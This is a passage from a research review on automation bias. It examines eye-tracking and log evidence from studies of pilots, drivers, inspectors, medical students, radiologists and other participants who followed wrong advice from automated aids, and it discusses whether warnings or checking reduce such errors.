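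The second AutoCAMS experiment does not support the idea that slower inspection prevents errors. Students who had experienced an early failure made fewer errors than other students, but Manzey and colleagues found no significant difference in verification time between the groups.

Times for individual gauges would be more informative than averages. If students who went on to catch the error had already spent longer on the gauges they opened before the first contradictory one, that extra time could not be a reaction to the contradiction. If they slowed down only at the contradictory gauge, they probably noticed the contradiction before slowing down.

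### Asking before the decision

The accounts make different predictions about what a student knows at different moments, so the way to separate them is to ask earlier. An experimenter could stop the simulation for some students as the critical reading disappears, for others just before they confirm or reject the diagnosis, and for others afterwards, as in the original experiment. For a student on the way to following the wrong diagnosis, the expected answers would be these:

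| What happened to the value | Asked as the reading disappears | Asked just before deciding | Asked after deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never taken in | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Taken in, then forgotten | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Known, then misremembered to fit the decision | Right | Right | Wrong |

The best question would be a forced choice between low, standard and high flow. Researchers would also ask students whose flow really was standard, to avoid mistaking a habit of answering "standard" for knowledge.

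Asking students about the nitrogen flow before they decide encourages them to think about it, so their later decisions could not be treated as natural. The experimenter would have to compare the share of questioned students who know the value just before deciding with the share of uninterrupted students who go on to err. Expecting questions can also change behaviour. Robbins and colleagues checked for this by having another 30 drivers do the same trials with no memory tests. The two groups approached, waited and crossed in much the same way, but the drivers who expected questions made longer fixations. Asking each person only one surprise question would avoid most of that problem, but it would require a much larger experiment. At the rate found in the second AutoCAMS experiment, even a thousand students would produce only about 57 errors after a complete check.

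It might take less work to answer this from the existing logs. The icon that students had to respond to appeared at random, so it must have come up between opening the critical gauge and deciding for some students but not for others. If forgetting causes these errors, they should be more common when the icon appeared after the gauge had closed, because an interruption at that point can disturb the memory of the value but cannot affect whether the student took it in. An icon that appeared while the value was still on the screen could affect either the memory or whether the student took the value in.

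## Does the pattern appear when eye movements are recorded in cockpits, cars and factories?

The readings in AutoCAMS appeared only after a click and soon vanished, which might have caused some of the errors. Most displays at work stay visible, and researchers have tracked what pilots, drivers and inspectors look at while using them. Some of these people also looked straight at a problem and did nothing about it. However, hardly any of them had received a wrong recommendation, and most of their errors were omission errors or late responses, so we cannot tell from these studies how often people follow wrong advice after a complete check.

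### Putting the display where people already look

In 1997, Duley and colleagues tested whether operators miss automation failures only because they are looking elsewhere. Participants steered a marker by hand while an automated system controlled a set of engine gauges superimposed on the steering display. They still monitored the gauges less well when the gauges were automated. The errors were omission errors, and the comparison with unautomated monitoring suggests that hard-to-read gauges were not the cause. But a display's position only roughly indicates where people look, since a person can follow a marker without fixating the gauge behind it.

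Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) did record eye movements. They asked experienced air traffic controllers to spot aircraft on conflicting courses, with and without an automated aid. When the aid did not flag a conflict, the controllers were less likely to detect it than when they worked without the aid. This too was an omission error, but the controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar less. Looking less can therefore explain at least some of the misses that occur with automation.

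### Nine pilots who looked at the wrong mode

Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens published an eye-tracking experiment in 2007 with 20 airline pilots who flew the Boeing 747-400, ten of them captains and ten first officers. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) had described the design when the data analysis was just beginning. Each pilot made a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles with a second pilot who worked with the experimenters. Air traffic control changed the route, altitude and speed along the way, so the pilots had to keep track of what the autopilot was doing. At three points the experimenters falsified the display of the automation's mode to see whether the pilots noticed.

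A mode is the rule the automation is currently following, and a short label on the main flight display shows which mode is active. During the cruise, the experimenters had the aircraft in VNAV ALT, a mode that would keep it level when it reached the point where it should start to descend. To descend there, it had to be in VNAV PTH. Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that four of the 20 pilots made sure they had the right mode in time. Nine of the other 16 fixated the VNAV ALT label and took no action. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and did not understand why.

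At most 13 pilots looked at the label (these nine and the four who had the right mode), so at least 69% of those who looked still made the error. The label was always in view and pilots didn't have to click on anything to see it, so looking without acting also happens with displays unlike the one in AutoCAMS.

The error was different, though, because no computer had recommended staying in VNAV ALT and the label correctly showed the active mode. The case is closest to an omission error, since nothing alerted the pilots to the problem. There was also no comparison without automation, and one is hard to imagine, because a pilot flying by hand has no autopilot mode to check.

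Mumaw and Billman suggest that the nine pilots may not have registered which mode was active, or may not have understood what it would do. A pilot who misunderstood the mode could read "VNAV ALT" correctly, repeat it when asked, and still expect the aircraft to descend. This would be neither looking but not seeing, because the pilot saw the label, nor discounting, because the pilot did not know that the label contradicted the plan. Such misunderstanding matters less in AutoCAMS, where the students had just passed a test on the system and a low flow plainly contradicted the diagnosis.

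Sarter and her co-authors tested the pilots' knowledge of the modes after the flight and concluded that gaps in it had contributed to the monitoring problems. They also found that pilots watched basic flight parameters, such as speed and altitude, much more than the mode labels, and often failed to verify modes they had selected themselves. Across the experiment, therefore, pilots failed because they did not look at the label, did not process it deeply enough, or did not know what it implied.

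Mumaw and Billman add that a pilot can notice a moving altitude scale in peripheral vision without fixating it, so even a missing fixation doesn't prove the pilot was unaware of the movement. They recommend testing separately whether a pilot knows what a display shows and whether they understand what that means for the flight.

### Drivers who watched the obstacle

In the test-track study *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues found a similar gap between looking and acting. The participants were 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on developing driving automation. Each sat at the wheel of a car that steered itself and kept its own distance behind a lead car for about 30 minutes. The lead car then swerved around an obstacle, either an inflatable dummy car or a full rubbish bag, about three seconds before the participant's car would reach it.

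The first 30 drivers were given only brief instructions to supervise the car, and the car braked for the obstacle by itself. Eleven looked away from the path ahead for more than eight seconds at a time. One was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Six steered to avoid it, and only one of them took the wheel before the automatic braking began.

For the other 76 drivers, the car did not brake. The experimenters told them more about their responsibility for the car, and told 60 of them in training that the system did not detect objects on the road. The car also reminded all 76 to watch the road when they looked away too long. These measures kept drivers' eyes on the path for 93% of the period from 15 to 10 seconds before the obstacle, compared with 76% in the first experiment. Even so, 21 of the 76 (28%) hit the obstacle. Reminders to hold the wheel didn't help either. Nine of the 30 drivers who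 had them crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who had the same training without them.

The researchers judged gaze from video and coded it only as on or off the path ahead. In the second experiment, the five drivers who crashed kept their eyes on the path throughout the last five seconds. The third experiment is less clear-cut, because six of the 16 drivers who crashed glanced away at some point in those five seconds, compared with three of the 44 who avoided the obstacle. Victor and colleagues describe all 21 drivers who crashed in the two experiments as having their eyes on the obstacle, but a few may have been looking away for part of the three seconds they had.

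The drivers' own accounts mostly point to a wrong expectation. Of the 16 who crashed in the third experiment, 11 said they had realised too late that they needed to act, and several drivers had thought the car would handle it. Drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.24 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.84 for those who did not. But they gave these ratings after the event, so some who had crashed may have been explaining their inaction to themselves.

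Victor and colleagues argue that the drivers attended to the obstacle but wrongly predicted what the car would do. This seems right for the last three seconds, because drivers could describe watching the obstacle and waiting for the car to respond, which resembles discounting more than looking but not seeing. The obstacle had also been briefly visible from a curve 14 seconds earlier, before the lead car hid it again. Ten of the 21 said they had not noticed it then, although their eyes were on the path. That could be looking but not seeing, but at those speeds the obstacle was roughly 200 metres away or more, and a rubbish bag is easy to miss at that distance even for an attentive driver.

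The drivers who crashed responded late or not at all. The car gave no advice, though half an hour of faultless steering may have led them to expect that it would cope. Some drivers also had a sensible reason to wait, because they knew they were in a controlled test and thought hitting the object would probably not be dangerous. Nobody drove the same route by hand, so it is impossible to tell how many of the 21 would have crashed anyway.

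The simulator experiment *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* compared manual driving with Level 2 driving, in which the car steers and controls its speed but the driver must supervise it. When hazards developed, drivers started their first relevant manoeuvre later under automation and had less time left before a collision. There was little sign that they had looked at the hazards later. Automation affected the time to the first fixation in only one case, involving a pedestrian who did not become a hazard, and the researchers suspected that this result was due to chance. The delay therefore seems to have arisen mainly between seeing the hazard and acting on it. Part of the delay could be physical, since drivers whose hands are off the wheel must first take hold of it.

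Drivers sometimes watch the road less under automation than when driving manually. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information*, a study of warnings in Level 2 cars, cites evidence that hands-off automation spreads drivers' gaze more widely and reduces their glances at safety-critical areas. The first group on the Volvo track, who had no reminders, also looked away for long periods.

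### Circuit boards that a robot had already checked

In industrial inspection, researchers can give people with and without automation exactly the same things to find. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to search 320 images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked components and soldering faults. Some worked alone. The others received boards that a robot appeared to have checked first, with red squares around the defects it had found. The robot marked every defect in the first 240 images and missed five in the last 80.

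The students who worked alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average, and those who followed the robot found 3.3. The students who followed the robot made omission errors, because they overlooked defects that it had not marked.

Cymek and colleagues tracked the students' search with a mouse rather than an eye tracker. The images were blurred except for a small square that the students moved, and the computer recorded which parts they had made sharp. Both groups uncovered around 90% of each board and took about the same time, speeding up from roughly 19 seconds per image to 11. Both said they had put a lot of effort into the search. Cymek and colleagues concluded that the students with the robot had probably kept up the physical routine of searching while paying less attention to what it revealed. They suggested that sharing the task with a robot might have reduced the students' mental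 effort.

The evidence for a difference is weaker than the published *p* value of 0.029 suggests. The test statistic, *Z* = −1.83, corresponds to a *p* value of about 0.07 if a difference in either direction counts, so the published value appears to count only the direction the researchers predicted. They also tested for group differences in search area and time only in the first three blocks, but the misses occurred in the fourth. The groups' averages for that block were similar too, but an average for a whole board doesn't show whether a student uncovered the spot with the defect, or how long the square stayed there.

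By the time the robot failed, the students working alone had been finding defects for themselves, while those with the robot had seen 72 defects, all already marked. The students with the robot may therefore have been less practised at spotting defects, or had less reason to expect an unmarked one, even if they attended to the boards just as closely. Because the students had to reveal the image with the mouse, the experiment also cannot help settle whether such errors occur on ordinary displays.

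### A red box around the wrong chocolate bar

Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, used a fully visible image and a precise eye tracker. In their first experiment, 30 participants had up to five seconds to judge whether each tray of 81 chocolate bars contained a faulty one. A simulated AI system first indicated whether it had classified the tray as faulty. In one block of trials, a red box also marked the supposed fault to explain the verdict. In another block, participants received only the verdict.

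With the boxes, participants took 1.6 seconds on average instead of 1.9 and made errors on 8.7% of trials instead of 14.3%, even though 30% of the trials contained a wrong verdict or a misplaced box. The boxes therefore did not appear to make people rely on the system so heavily that its mistakes cancelled out the benefit.

The boxes did cause errors in one situation. In a tenth of the trials, the AI correctly called the tray faulty but put the box around an intact bar instead of the fault. Participants made more errors on these trays with the box than with the verdict alone. They also spent less time searching the rest of the tray and looked at the fault less often. Participants differed greatly, so the average does not describe how each of them searched.

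Participants who inspected the marked bar, found nothing wrong and called the tray okay overruled the AI's correct verdict because its explanation was wrong. This was not simple obedience, since anyone who blindly accepted the verdict would have correctly called the tray faulty. Their mistake was closest to an omission error, because they missed a fault that the box had not marked.

The eye movements suggest that these errors, unlike those of the nine pilots, came mainly from an incomplete search. A participant who never looked at the faulty bar had no chance to discount the fault or to look at it without noticing it. Both blocks included the AI's verdict, so comparing them shows only the effect of the box, not of the AI system as a whole. Müller and colleagues also had the participants inspect some trays without any AI support, but they left those results out of the article.

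## What happens when clinicians look at the evidence and the software is wrong?

Unlike nearly all of the pilots, drivers and inspectors, the medical students in the prescribing experiment had received wrong advice. A log recorded whether they opened the page of the drug reference that contradicted it. They followed the advice almost half of the times they opened that page. Researchers have also tracked the gaze of people reading mammograms with AI that makes mistakes, but the errors were mostly cancers that the AI had not marked.

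### A prescribing system with false alerts

Lyell and colleagues asked each of the 120 students to prescribe for nine fictional patients. Each patient came with a short history and a list of three or eight medicines, one of which was dangerous for that patient. The student was supposed to prescribe all the others. For three of the patients, the software raised an alert against the dangerous medicine only. For another three, it missed the dangerous medicine and raised a false alert against a safe one. For the last three, the students knew they were working without alerts. The experimenters had told them that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check with the drug reference.

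Students prescribed the dangerous medicine in 49% of cases when they worked without the software. Correct alerts reduced this to 8%, but when the software failed to warn them, students prescribed it in 78% of cases.

The experiment also has a baseline for commission errors, which the flight-simulation experiment lacked. Students left out the safe medicine in 7% of cases without the software and in 64% when the software gave a false alert against it.

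The drug reference had a page for each medicine, and the log recorded which pages a student opened and for how long. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, analysed this log for six of each student's nine patients. They left out the other three because an extra task had interrupted the students' reading.

| Situation | Students opened the page for that medicine | Errors after opening it | Errors without opening it |
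|---|---|---|---|
| False alert against a safe medicine | 111 of 227 cases (49%) | 46% | 83% |
| Dangerous medicine, software gave no alert | 37 of 240 cases (15%) | 46% | 83% |
| Dangerous medicine, no software | 113 of 240 cases (47%) | 35% | 57% |

The first row shows commission errors and the second shows omission errors. The matching percentages in these two rows are a coincidence. A case is one student prescribing for one patient, so each student can appear up to twice in the same row.

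The alerts changed which pages students read. Students opened the page for a wrongly flagged medicine about half the time. But when the software failed to flag the dangerous medicine, they opened that medicine's page only a third as often as they did without the software. Overall, they spent 34% of their time reading the reference without the software, 27% when it was wrong and 18% when it was right.

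Less checking explains only part of the rise in omission errors. The students missed 47% of the dangerous medicines without the software and 77% when it failed to warn them, a rise of 30 percentage points. If they had opened the page equally often in both conditions, and the error rates in the table had stayed the same, the rise would have been only 7 to 12 points smaller. Most of the rise came from students who did not open the page in either condition. Without the software, these students caught 43% of the dangerous medicines, presumably from what they already knew, but with it they caught only 17%.

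### Fifty-one errors after opening the right page

Of the 147 commission errors, 51 (35%) came after the student had opened the page that contradicted the alert. The three AutoCAMS experiments, done in a different laboratory with a different task, produced fewer than half as many errors of this kind in total. The log also records how many students opened the page and resisted the alert, so we can calculate the risk of error after checking. It was 46%, whereas the AutoCAMS articles give only a lower limit for this risk.

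Opening the page probably helped, because students who didn't open it followed the false alert 83% of the time. But the students who opened it may already have been more careful or more suspicious of the alert.

A pharmacist and one of the researchers had checked that the pages contained enough information to identify the errors, so opening the right page was arguably a complete check. But it was harder than reading the nitrogen gauge, because to reject a false alert about a drug interaction, a student had to read a page and confirm that it did not mention the interaction. Some students did this and overrode the alert, giving reasons such as "There is not any interaction listed on the drug information." Others may have skimmed the page, found nothing, and assumed they had missed the interaction.

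The pages were hard to use even without the software. Students who opened the page for a dangerous medicine prescribed it 35% of the time when they had no alerts, compared with 46% when the software had failed to warn them. With only 37 cases in the second group, that difference could easily be due to chance, so the omission errors after opening the page may have had little to do with the software. The software seems to have had more to do with the commission errors. Students rarely withheld the safe medicines when there was no alert, but with a false alert they withheld them in 46% of cases even after opening the page.

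Lyell and colleagues connect these errors with looking but not seeing. Students who followed a false alert spent 24% of their time on the reference pages, compared with 30% for those who resisted it. But this measure includes every reference page a student opened for that patient, so it does not show how long the contradicting page was open. Students who noticed a contradiction also had a reason to keep reading, which could explain part of the difference.

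Their separate analysis of mental effort fits this explanation less well. Students who made omission errors had put less effort into the task than those who did not, as expected if they were not processing what they read. There was no such difference for commission errors.

The interrupted cases offer some evidence about whether students followed false alerts because they forgot what they had read. In these cases, students had to stop reading drug information and work out a dose, which required keeping three pieces of information in mind. If forgetting was the cause, the interruption should have made them follow false alerts more often. They followed them less often, in 59.5% of interrupted cases and 69.2% of similar cases without an interruption, though the difference is probably due to chance. The interruption did not necessarily come on the page that mattered, and students could reopen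 any page, so the result is weaker evidence about displays like the one in AutoCAMS, where the readings vanished.

Nobody asked the students what they had read on the page, so some may have been discounting it. A student who read that the medicine was fine but still felt unsure might have withheld it, because leaving out a medicine the patient needs can look like the safer mistake.

### Three ways to miss a cancer

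On a mammogram, unlike a page of text, the critical evidence is in one known place, so researchers can measure whether a reader looked at it and for how long. In 1978 Harold Kundel, Calvin Nodine and Dennis Carmody used such measurements to classify the lung nodules that radiologists had missed on chest X-rays. If the radiologist's gaze never came near the nodule, they called the miss a search error. If it rested there only briefly, they called it a recognition error, since the radiologist had apparently not picked out the nodule as worth examining. If it stayed there for a long time and the radiologist still reported nothing, they called it a decision error. Later researchers have often drawn the line between brief and long at about one second.

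The scheme is useful for asking why people err with the evidence in front of them. A search error is an incomplete check, a recognition error resembles looking but not seeing, and discounting the contradictory evidence would be a decision error.

The match is imperfect. An experienced radiologist can decide to dismiss a lesion in half a second, and that would count as a recognition error. Radiologists also make decision errors without any software, because some cancers look harmless. A decision error is therefore evidence of discounting only if the same reader would have called the lesion suspicious without the AI's advice.

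### Fourteen cancers that the AI did not mark

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, recorded the gaze of ten people who read mammograms for the British breast screening programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers first examined 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later, they examined the same cases with a commercial AI system that outlined suspicious regions and gave each a score out of 100. The AI missed the cancer in 14 of the cases and marked something harmless in another 14.

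For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. A typical reader therefore found ten of these cancers alone and five or six with the AI, and the extra misses were omission errors.

Their gaze changed much less in these cases, from 0.47 fixations per second without the AI to 0.44 with it, a drop of about 6%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives a median reading time of 25 seconds for cases in which the AI marked nothing. Over 25 seconds, that drop is less than one fixation. If detection had fallen in proportion to fixations, a reader who found ten cancers without the AI would have missed, on average, less than one of them with it.

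Such a small change could still matter if the missing fixation was the one that would have landed on the cancer. But the published summaries of the gaze data give only averages for whole cases. Without a figure for gaze on the cancer itself, nobody can sort the misses into search, recognition and decision errors. People looking at a picture also usually make about three fixations per second, so a rate below one half per second suggests that the count left out many fixations, perhaps because a fixation had to last a long time to be counted.

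Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, writes that the eye-tracking data "explained the mechanism". The data show that readers looked slightly less and missed many more cancers, but not that looking less caused the misses.

The summaries also differ on a second gaze result, a fall in average fixation length from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. AuntMinnie reports it for the cases where the AI missed a cancer, while the researchers' abstract reports it for the cases where the AI marked something harmless. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, supports the abstract by quoting Taib and colleagues on "a quicker, more superficial review" of the false marks. If the abstract is right, the shorter fixations came in cases where the readers' decisions had improved, so looking more briefly did not make them more likely to follow the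 false marks. With the AI, they correctly cleared 39% of these healthy women, compared with 21% without it.

The improvement on the healthy women suggests another explanation for the missed cancers. With the AI, readers sent fewer women for further tests in both kinds of case. Readers who had become more reluctant to call anything suspicious would do this even if they still looked in the same places. A reader might make a decision error by noticing a faint shadow, seeing that the AI had not marked it, and letting it pass.

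Low scores may have encouraged such reluctance even where the AI marked something. AuntMinnie describes a normal mammogram with three false marks, two scored at 35% and one at 10%. Six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious when working alone, but only two did so with the AI. A mark scored at 10% draws attention to a region but also implies that it is probably harmless, so readers who dismissed the mark were not necessarily resisting the AI's advice.

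The round with the AI always came second, so the readers might have become more cautious over the six weeks for other reasons. No group read the cases twice unaided, so the experiment cannot rule this out. It is a less likely explanation of the gaze results, because Hall reports that Taib and colleagues found no change in fixations when the AI was right. A general effect of reading the cases a second time should have appeared there too. But the changes they did find were so small that the experiment could easily have missed one when the AI was right.

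### Searching less and finding more

A larger experiment found a bigger reduction in search and better performance. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues had 12 screening radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, with and without AI. The share of the breast that the radiologists searched, measured as the area within 2.5 degrees of any fixation, fell from 11.1% without AI to 9.5% with it, a drop of about a seventh. They looked at the cancers for longer with AI, 5.4 seconds on average instead of 4.4.

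The readers' accuracy, measured by the area under the curve, rose from 0.93 to 0.97. The area under the curve is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2%, although that difference could be due to chance, and reading time hardly changed.

Looking at less of the image is therefore fine, or even useful, when the AI directs attention to the right place, but it could be harmful when the AI has marked the wrong place or nothing at all. Gommers and colleagues report averages over all the cases. The AI raised accuracy overall, so it must usually have helped, and we can learn little from these averages about what happens when it fails. The results do show that searching less of the image is not by itself a sign of automation bias.

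AI does not always narrow the search either. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study with chest X-rays, radiologists with computer-aided detection found lesions sooner and looked at them for longer, but they also covered more of the lungs and took more time overall. (Computer-aided detection is the older name for software that marks suspicious areas on a medical image.)

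### When radiologists accept a wrong verdict

False marks did not lead Taib's readers to send more healthy women for further tests than when they worked alone, but wrong advice has swayed other radiologists about images they were examining. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to give the system credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

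These gaps overstate the harm, because correct suggestions probably raised accuracy above what the radiologists would have achieved alone. Even so, when the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time. They presumably looked at each mammogram before rating it, but without gaze records we can't tell how closely they examined the relevant part.

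Experience made more of a difference in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, which tested nine readers on brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 scans as normal without the AI, but only 7 of 30 when it wrongly marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as normal with or without the AI. Experience may help explain why false marks did not make Taib's readers send more healthy women for further tests. The form of the advice probably matters too, because readers can simply accept a suggested rating but have to make most of the judgement themselves when they see a mark with a low score.

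### Cancers that people called benign

Better search will not prevent every error if wrong advice can change how people judge something they have already found. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, found signs of this in people with no medical training. They taught 40 participants to recognise four cancers and four benign masses, then showed them 400 mammograms, half of which contained one of these masses. On mammograms with a mass, a red box surrounded the mass 60% of the time and another spot 20% of the time, and was absent on the rest. Participants first reported whether there was a mass and, if they said yes, whether it was cancerous or benign.

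When the box was in the wrong place, participants missed more masses. When they did report a mass, they were more likely to call a cancer benign, but no more likely to call a benign mass cancerous. Kunar and Watson conclude that the wrong box affected the decision as well as the search, perhaps because a mass outside the box seemed more likely to be harmless.

Another explanation is possible because participants never had to point to the mass. Some may have said "yes" only because of the red box, without having seen the cancer elsewhere in the image. In the same experiment, a box on a mammogram with no mass made participants more likely to report one. If they then looked at the smooth tissue inside the box and answered "benign", they would be wrong whenever the real mass was a cancer and right by luck whenever it was benign. That would produce the same pattern of errors even if the box had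 no effect on how participants judged a mass they had found. Asking participants to click on the mass before classifying it would separate the two explanations.

Kunar and Watson also note that the effect appeared in only some of their laboratory's experiments. The effect is therefore fairly weak evidence that wrong advice acts at the decision stage, but it is still a reason to take that possibility seriously.

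In the next two experiments, the researchers tested whether a warning would help. They told half the participants to ignore the boxes because they were often wrong, and told the other half that the boxes were helpful. When half of the mammograms contained a cancer, the warned participants missed fewer cancers outside the box and raised fewer false alarms. When only one in ten contained a cancer, which is closer to real screening, the warning reduced false alarms but not misses. In both experiments, the boxes still influenced participants who had been told to ignore them.

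A bright red box attracts the eye whether or not the viewer trusts it, which could explain why the warning worked only partly. Patterson and Kunar (2024) removed the box in *The message matters*. In four experiments with 152 participants in total, a message beside the mammogram said that a cancer was present or likely, without marking a location. Participants still missed more cancers when the system failed to report them, and raised more false alarms when it wrongly reported one. Such a message can't draw the eye to the wrong part of the breast, but it could still lead people to stop searching sooner when it gives no warning, or change how much evidence they need before they call something a cancer.

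## Does getting people to examine the evidence prevent the error?

The medical students who opened the right page of the drug reference followed false alerts less often than those who did not, but they may already have been more careful. Experimenters can avoid this problem by randomly choosing whom to encourage to check. If people err because they don't look, getting them to look more should reduce their errors. But if they look more and err just as often, either they are looking in the wrong place or something goes wrong after they look.

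### Responsibility and reminders

In a flight simulation, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) made some participants responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) reports that these participants verified the automation's recommendations more and showed less automation bias. The extra checking may not have caused the improvement, because responsibility may also have made people think harder about what they read.

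In another flight-simulation experiment that Skitka and colleagues published the same year, two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. Participants who learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify did better than those who were only prompted to verify. Learning about the bias may have helped because participants then knew what mistake to guard against.

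Kupfer and colleagues tested the effects of a warning and of responsibility in a hiring task. Their 93 participants, mostly psychology students, chose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. The front page of a dashboard rated each applicant's suitability. For each job, it overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one whose academic title it had not recognised. Participants could discover these errors only by opening the applicants' profiles.

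Some participants read a warning that similar systems make errors, with an instruction to check all the relevant information. Others read that data-protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. The rest received only basic instructions.

The warning increased some kinds of checking. For the first job, warned participants opened an average of 15 pages of detail about the applicants' education, abilities and personality, compared with 8 for those with basic instructions. For the second job, they spent 32 seconds reading transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot, compared with 15 seconds for those with basic instructions. But warned participants did not choose reliably better applicants. They averaged 4.39 correct choices out of five for each job, while participants with basic instructions averaged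 4.10 for the first job and 4.46 for the second.

Scores were already above four out of five, which left little room for improvement. People also did some of their extra checking in the chatbot transcripts, where they could not have found the dashboard's errors. The warning hardly changed how many main profile pages they opened.

Participants who were told they were legally responsible felt more responsible, but they didn't check reliably more or choose better. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that responsibility may help only when people are responsible for how they reach a decision, not just for the outcome. That explanation fits poorly, since these participants expected questions about their reasoning. Kupfer and colleagues also suggest that people in any experiment expect the researchers to evaluate them, so the other groups may have felt responsible too. This is plausible, but it should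 also have applied to the earlier flight simulation, where responsibility did help.

Across all participants, those who spent more time on the profiles and opened more of them tended to choose better applicants, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.49. As with the medical students, this may only mean that careful people both examined more and chose better. Kupfer and colleagues logged which pages people opened but did not report how often someone opened an overrated applicant's profile and selected that applicant anyway.

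The warned participants rated their own decisions 4.26 out of five, compared with 3.72 for those given basic instructions. Two of the four questions behind this score asked whether they had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the dashboard's ratings unchecked, so the score partly measures checking. Still, a warning could do harm if it makes people more confident without making them more accurate.

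### Warnings when the evidence is in plain view

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) showed participants the evidence directly, so they did not need to open anything. Participants classified images of fictional tissue samples as positive or negative according to whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI system displayed its own answer above each image. It classified 50 of the 60 samples correctly but gave the wrong answer for the other ten, in which 60% of the cells were one colour and 40% the other.

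The table shows how often participants misclassified those ten samples.

| Experiment | With AI and a warning | With AI and no warning | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (175 people) | 13% | 29% | Not tested |
| Second (198 people) | 17% | About 30% | Not tested |
| Third (243 people) | 32% | 35% | 4% |

In the first experiment, the warning said that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. Another group read instead that 80% were correct, and misclassified 20% of the critical samples. The difference between these two groups could easily be due to chance. In the other two experiments, the warning said only that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes.

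The samples were easy, as the results of the participants without AI in the third experiment show. The AI's influence must therefore have caused nearly all the aided participants' errors, even though the cells that contradicted the AI were on the screen at the same time. Vicente and Matute did not track anyone's gaze, so we can't tell whether the warning made people look at the cells for longer, or whether those who erred had looked at them properly.

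The same general warning reduced errors by about 12 percentage points in the second experiment and by three in the third, where the difference was not reliable. Across the two experiments combined, error rates were about 24% with the warning and 32% without it. A warning probably helps a little on this task, but people who received one still did much worse than people with no AI.

Knowing that the AI made mistakes did not fully protect people either. In the second experiment, 93% of the warned participants and 82% of the others said afterwards that they had noticed errors in its recommendations. Even if everyone who noticed no errors had followed the AI on all ten critical samples, the participants who did notice errors would still have misclassified 11% of those samples in the warned group and about 14% in the unwarned group. Some may have noticed the errors only after following several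 of them.

The wrong advice still affected people after the AI was switched off. In the third experiment, people who had worked with the AI without a warning then misclassified 24% of the critical samples, compared with 6% for people who had never had it. Vicente and Matute conclude that people had picked up the AI's bias. If so, wrong advice can change how people judge what they see, and telling them to look again may not correct that. Warned participants misclassified 15%, and Vicente and Matute argue that the warning protected them at this stage. The evidence for this is weak, because warned and unwarned participants did not differ reliably when compared directly.

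### Deciding before the advice appears

Another way to make people work through the evidence is to ask for their own answer before they see the computer's. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people in Spain to judge the guilt of defendants in three criminal cases. Everyone first read witness testimony that pointed clearly towards guilt or innocence. Half then gave a verdict before seeing a supposed AI system's assessment, while the others saw the assessment first. In the third case, the AI contradicted the testimony.

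Of the 74 people who judged this case before seeing the AI's assessment, 49 (66%) gave the verdict that the testimony supported. All 74 then saw the assessment, which was wrong, and could confirm it or change it. Only 32 (43%) gave the correct verdict this time. Of the 76 people who saw the assessment first, 26 (34%) gave the correct verdict when they had to confirm or change it. The difference between 43% and 34% could easily be due to chance.

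Only 25 of the 150 people accepted the wrong assessment outright, ten who had judged first and 15 who had not. Most of the others who failed to give the correct verdict must have chosen the only remaining option, a medium probability of guilt. At least 17 of the 49 people who had started with the correct verdict abandoned it, and no more than ten of them can have switched to the AI's answer. Counting only outright acceptance therefore misses much of the influence of wrong advice. Moving to a medium probability can be a reasonable response to disagreement with a system of unknown accuracy, though the testimony had not changed.

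Agudo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 260 people, nine cases and less ambiguous testimony. People who judged before seeing the AI's assessments again started with more accurate judgements. But after seeing the assessments, 31% of them gave correct verdicts in all three cases where the AI was wrong, almost the same as the 30% of people who saw the assessments first.

Radiologists were also about equally likely to follow wrong advice in either order, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. In an experiment led by Filippo Pesapane, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, with AI, and with AI plus heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI. The sessions were at least a month apart. The researchers secretly changed 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category on the scale radiologists use to rate suspicion.

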